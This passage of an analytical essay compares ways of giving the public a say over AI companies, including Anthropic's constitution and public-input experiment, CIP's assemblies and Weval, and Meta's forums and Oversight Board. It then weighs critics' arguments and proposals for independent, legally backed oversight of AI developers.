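In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a new 79-page constitution that explains the reasons behind the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote that it had sought feedback from "various external experts" and earlier Claude models, and that it expected to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the acknowledgements list fifteen outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic has not described any public vote or representative panel behind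 the document, so the current constitution appears to rest on expert advice and not on the method tested in 2023.

Anthropic does gather wider views in other ways. In a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the team behind the study turns its research into changes to Claude's behaviour. The company has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. However, the users who answered were self-selected, Anthropic chose whom to invite to the discussions, and its staff decide how to act on what both groups say.

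Anthropic (2026) promises in its *Public Benefit Report* to publish "an honest accounting of our work" every year. This commits Anthropic to reporting but leaves it free to reject what people ask for.

### The Collective Intelligence Project

CIP does not sell a chatbot, so it can put the same questions to the public on behalf of several developers, or independently. It began in 2023 with what it calls alignment assemblies, which were meant to find out what people wanted from AI and pass the answers to organisations that could act on them. In an early assembly with OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements to show which risks from AI they considered most pressing. The work with Anthropic went furthest, because Anthropic had agreed to train a model on the result.

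Unlike a citizens' assembly, an alignment assembly need not involve discussion or produce a joint recommendation. CIP gave up some depth of deliberation for a process cheap enough to repeat with many people.

CIP's later Global Dialogues extend this approach beyond the United States. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer open questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. Repeated rounds can track changes in opinion, which matters if views shift as quickly as OpenAI's grant winners found. CIP sets the questions and publishes the results, but developers don't have to respond to them.

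Weval, which CIP launched in 2025, lets people turn their expectations of AI models into tests. A teacher or a community group can write prompts and criteria for a good answer, and the platform runs them on many models and publishes the scores. This addresses a gap in the Anthropic experiment, where people stated principles but could not check whether the model followed them. But the people who write Weval's tests are not a representative sample, and an AI model does much of the marking. A poor score may embarrass developers, but they don't have to change anything in response.

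### Direct input without authority

Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums differ the most. Meta's forums only inform staff, whereas Anthropic's experiment used the public's statements, lightly edited, in the training process, without anyone having to persuade a product manager. The experiment's effect is also much easier to trace, because the researchers could compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical one trained on the company's own principles.

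This direct technical route did not give the public authority over the model. The researchers decided which public to ask, which statements to remove, how to score the rest and how many to keep. Anthropic had made no commitment to release the resulting model or to train later ones in the same way, and it could write a new constitution in 2026 without consulting the people who had voted. Huang and colleagues say that their method does not cover public input into a company's organisational or governance decisions, and warn that the method could distract from the need for such input.

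By contrast, Harris's Oversight Board has a binding promise from the company but no say over how a system is built. Anthropic could have made a similar promise by committing to train its next commercial model on whatever principles passed the vote. None of the AI efforts below includes such a commitment.

| Effort | Who sets the agenda | Who takes part | How views are combined | Where the result enters | What the public gets in return |
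|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own AI forums, 2023–2025 | Meta, with Stanford | 550 to 1,545 people per forum | Ratings before and after discussion | Staff briefings | Published results and general updates |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI's list, plus teams' own questions | At least 500 people per team | Differs by team | OpenAI's later research | Public reports and open code |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, August 2025 | OpenAI chooses the prompts | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Researchers and AI infer proposals from rankings | Model Spec, after internal review | Open data and reasons for some refusals |
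| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Researchers set the topic, participants add statements | 1,002 American adults | Votes, scored for agreement across groups | Training of a research model | Published constitution, data and code |
| CIP's Global Dialogues and Weval | CIP, or whoever writes the test | About 1,000 people per dialogue; anyone on Weval | Votes on answers; test scores | Only where a developer chooses to use it | Published results, with no promise from developers |

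## Does public deliberation share power if the company is not bound by it?

The main objection to Meta's Community Forums is that they leave all the power with Meta. The company picks the question, may ignore the answer, and can stop holding forums whenever it likes. It also gains legitimacy whatever the result, because it can present a result it likes as what the public wants and respond to any other by thanking participants for their perspective.

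The objection holds even if everyone at Meta is sincere. People share power with a company only if they can sometimes get their way against its wishes, and the forums give them no way to do that. This is a problem for Harris, who complained that a few companies held too much power.

### Consultation and delegated power

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, distinguished being consulted from sharing power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may learn about a plan and comment on it but cannot make anyone act on their comments. Citizens have real power only on the top three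 rungs. In a partnership, they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, they have the dominant say over a particular programme, and with citizen control, they run it.

Arnstein's ladder ranks forms of participation only by how much power they give people. Her examples of consultation, one of the rungs, included attitude surveys and public hearings. Meta's forums combine a survey with a well-briefed meeting, so they belong on the same rung. Deliberation makes participants' views better informed, but this doesn't move the forums up the ladder because it doesn't give participants more power.

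The Oversight Board's policy advice fits what Arnstein calls placation, where powerholders accept advice but keep the "right to judge the legitimacy or feasibility" of it. The Board's rulings on individual posts come closer to delegated power, since Meta has promised to carry them out even when it disagrees. But Arnstein had ordinary residents in mind, whereas Meta has delegated some power to a Board of about twenty experts and none to the public.

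### Different complaints from different critics

Aviv Ovadya, who has worked on democratic processes for technology, complained in 2023 that Meta's process lacked transparency and that its participants lacked power. Meta could fix both faults and keep the forums by saying in advance what it would do with the results and then showing that it had done it.

In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Internet Policy Review, 2024), the legal scholars Cohen and Suzor argue that people also need ways to challenge a company's decisions from outside, as citizens can challenge a government through courts and ombudsmen. No forum can supply these. Deliberation aimed at consensus can hide that some people lost the argument or never took part. The company may also keep contentious matters off the agenda. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs tend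 to ask the public for quick input on narrow questions and seldom involve it in deciding which problems to work on.

Their worry about false consensus applies only weakly to Meta's forums, where participants rate proposals separately and need not agree. Their worry about agendas applies strongly, since the forum on AI glasses did not offer an independent board as an option. Making a forum binding would not solve this problem, because Meta could promise to obey the public on chatbot memory and never ask it about anything else.

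Cohen and Suzor argue that outside challenges can work only if affected people can organise, different bodies hold different powers, and the public has information that does not come from the company. Suzor has some interest in the matter because he is a member of the Oversight Board, although the argument would also justify challenges to the Board itself.

Evelyn Douek criticizes the Board in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). She points out that it has no legal authority and that its decisions have force "only insofar and for as long as Meta" agrees that they do. She credits the Board with real independence and with reforms that activists had sought for years without success. But she also finds that it has often avoided the hardest questions, which it was supposed to settle, and has still won wide acceptance. Newspapers report its decisions much as they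 report court rulings, and legal databases list them.

Douek concludes that legitimacy is a poor measure of whether an institution does its job. If she is right, it is not enough for a forum to win people's trust, one possible ground for Harris's argument. Participants might leave a forum trusting Meta more even though the company has changed nothing.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the forums can reply that advice often changes decisions. The best evidence comes from Meta's Oversight Board. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and Board member, said in a podcast interview (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, 2026) that before joining he kept asking whether its decisions were binding. He now thinks the non-binding recommendations have had the bigger impact. Many of the rulings correct obvious mistakes, such as Meta's failure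 to remove a thinly disguised post urging transgender people to kill themselves, which its own rules already prohibited. The Board contributed more by asking whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise such disguises. Yoshino also credits the Board with getting Meta to label manipulated media.

This reply refutes the view that only binding decisions matter. It is a weaker defense of the forums, because the Board has permanent staff and can return to a subject year after year. Forum participants go home after a weekend, and no one is responsible for asking Meta why if it does nothing with their views.

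A second defence is that a duty to answer in public makes advice harder to ignore. A Board committee tracks how Meta responds to its recommendations and publishes an assessment, so an unexplained refusal is easy to spot. Meta's forums have nothing similar. OpenAI came closer when it gave reasons for refusing particular changes to its Model Spec. The defence is sound, but it supports a duty that Meta has yet to adopt for its forums.

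The most serious reply is that a small sample has no electoral mandate to bind a company, since nobody voted for the people who discussed chatbots in 2023. Cohen and Suzor, although critical of the companies, similarly warn that deliberating citizens often lack the mandate and the knowledge to judge what absent people need.

A panel's lack of an electoral mandate limits what it should decide, but doesn't show that all its conclusions must be advisory. It is also a poor reason to give Meta the last word, since nobody elected its executives either. Small groups already make binding decisions when the law authorises them. A jury usually has twelve members chosen partly by lot, and people accept its verdict because it answers one defined question under rules that others wrote. In British Columbia, the provincial government promised in advance to put the proposal of its citizens' assembly on electoral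 reform to a referendum, so that voters could supply the mandate the assembly lacked.

### The Oversight Board's record

The Oversight Board is the better test of whether a company will give up power, because Meta promised to obey some of its decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

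According to Yoshino, Meta has always obeyed the rulings on posts. The Cambodian case is the most persuasive example because Meta complied at some risk to its business, rather than simply correcting a mistake. Meta had argued for leaving up Hun Sen's video, and Board members feared that he might respond to its removal by expelling Facebook or shutting down the country's internet, but Meta still took it down.

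The 75% figure is harder to interpret. It counts partial adoption and gives a small change to a notice the same weight as a major policy change. The Board also chooses what to recommend, so it could raise the figure by asking for things Meta was likely to accept.

Some of the changes are real. Turner (2026) reports in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company made its notices more specific when it removes content after a government reports a breach of local law. Notification rates then rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. But Douek complains that the Board tracks whether Meta carries out its advice without tracking whether users are better off. The notification figures also don't show whether a notice helped anyone get a wrongly removed post restored.

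In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on hate speech and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation. It did so without the Oversight Board's input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Three months later the Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior checks on their human rights effects, TheWrap reported. The episode is strong evidence for the objection because Meta had never agreed to consult the Board before changing policy, and so broke no promise by leaving it out.

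The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others, responded by urging the whole Board to resign. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members To Take A Stand* (2020) records a similar demand from other campaigners in July 2020, before the Board had decided any cases. They wanted its American members to leave unless those members gained the power to deal with voter suppression and climate denial. Resignation is probably the strongest sanction members have, but it would end whatever influence they had.

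The Board's funding is another weak point. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair Carozza says Meta has paid for the Board's work through 2028. As with the earlier grants, Meta can't take the money back but doesn't have to provide more. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* relayed a Platformer report that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta and the Board were reportedly discussing a compromise, which might include a full split, with the Board left to serve other platforms and find its own money.

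Working for other companies would make the Board less dependent on Meta, but Meta has a say in whether that happens. The Board had taken formal steps towards it, though Meta had so far declined to go ahead, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an Engadget report from the same month. AInauten's summary of the report adds that some AI companies had privately signalled interest, according to an unnamed source. None had done so publicly by July, when *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the Board's attempt to extend its influence.

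Yoshino said companies had also turned the Board down because they saw it as an arm of Meta, did not want to give a competitor the credit, and could read its published opinions for free. Klonick, who co-hosted the interview, added that several platforms had considered creating their own boards but decided they did not need one because their reputations were not bad enough.

Some critics go further and say the Board protects Meta from regulation. Yoshino replied that he had seen no evidence of this, and that the Board had not slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act did become law, which counts against the strongest version of the charge. But nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without the Board, and Yoshino is defending a body he belongs to.

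### What Board members ask of AI companies

Board members Yoshino and Lemos now recommend parts of the Board's model to AI developers. They were responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for both legislation and self-governance. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Some decisions would bind the company, and it would have to respond publicly to the rest. The funding would be irrevocable, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. The bodies would judge companies by standards the companies could not change for convenience, such as international human rights law.

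By these criteria, Yoshino and Lemos find fault with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board of directors. They call the trust innovative, but object that its governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve for only one year and that shareholders can override them. The trust does have one advantage over the Oversight Board, whose binding power is limited to individual posts. The directors the trust appoints can in principle influence any company decision, including whether to release a model.

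Suzanne Nossel, another Board member, also drew on her experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), which discusses what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A company that expects commercial pressure to weaken its principles could likewise bind itself in advance. Yoshino and Lemos report that Nossel has also criticised Anthropic's constitution for Claude because it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

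On 1 October 2026 the whole Oversight Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a Sina Finance news flash (2026), the Board said an oversight body needs diverse members, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The Board itself does not fully meet the last condition, because all its money comes from Meta.

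Yoshino, a Board member, said that if the Board were starting today, many companies would pay for it, but that even then no single body should oversee them all. A founding member made a similar case in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The article proposes an industry-wide fund and a body that can act before harm occurs, and it calls for "user councils" alongside expert boards. Yoshino and Lemos give ordinary users no comparable role. By a representative body they mean overseers from many regions and cultures, so they adopt Harris's idea of an independent institution but not his idea of public deliberation.

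These authors have an interest in the outcome, since the Board needs new work and new funding. People who champion public deliberation often have an interest too. Ovadya has helped to develop such processes, and Alice Siu works at the Stanford lab that runs Meta's forums. Their experience makes their advice worth having but also gives them reasons to favour the kind of institution they know.

Nobody has yet explained convincingly what an AI board would rule on. Yoshino and Lemos argue that the problem of restraining private power is the same as in content moderation, even if the technical questions differ. But Kevin Frazier, Yoshino's other interviewer, said that ruling on a hateful post is easy, while very few people would have the knowledge, time and resources to judge a case about an AI agent that could replace thousands of workers within days. A board could more easily check whether a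 company had kept a specific promise, such as completing certain tests before a release.

### Oversight backed by law

A company can withdraw a promise it made voluntarily, so many critics want legal authority behind any oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most securities brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI standards body with the same legal backing would have a power that the Oversight Board lacks. If membership were voluntary, a company could leave as soon as it disliked a result.

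Independent evaluators are a more modest option. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for every leading AI company to let outside experts work inside it and assess its models, safeguards and serious incidents. The evaluators would control what they publish and could not accept payment that depended on their findings. This would supply the independent information that Cohen and Suzor call for, but the company would still decide how to respond to it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, questions whether Anthropic's version of embedded evaluation would provide meaningful oversight.

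The news site Common Dreams (2026) reported that other campaigners reject self-regulation altogether. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four open letters on AI governance from that year, including one signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. He found that all four treated independent oversight as essential, but that few people had signed more than one, which he took as a sign of poor coordination.

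Most of these proposals would transfer power to experts or officials. A legislature could give the public some power by requiring a citizens' assembly on certain questions, such as whether chatbots may form romantic relationships with users. The law would set the question and the timetable, and the company would have to adopt the assembly's answer or persuade a regulator that it had good reason not to. Meta would then no longer control the agenda, the response or whether the process continued, and elected lawmakers would provide the mandate that participants lack.

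It would also be slow, and it would suit questions about values better than technical ones about safety. It could not easily match the geographical reach of Meta's forums, which have included people from Brazil, India and Nigeria, who do not elect the Congress that can bind Meta.
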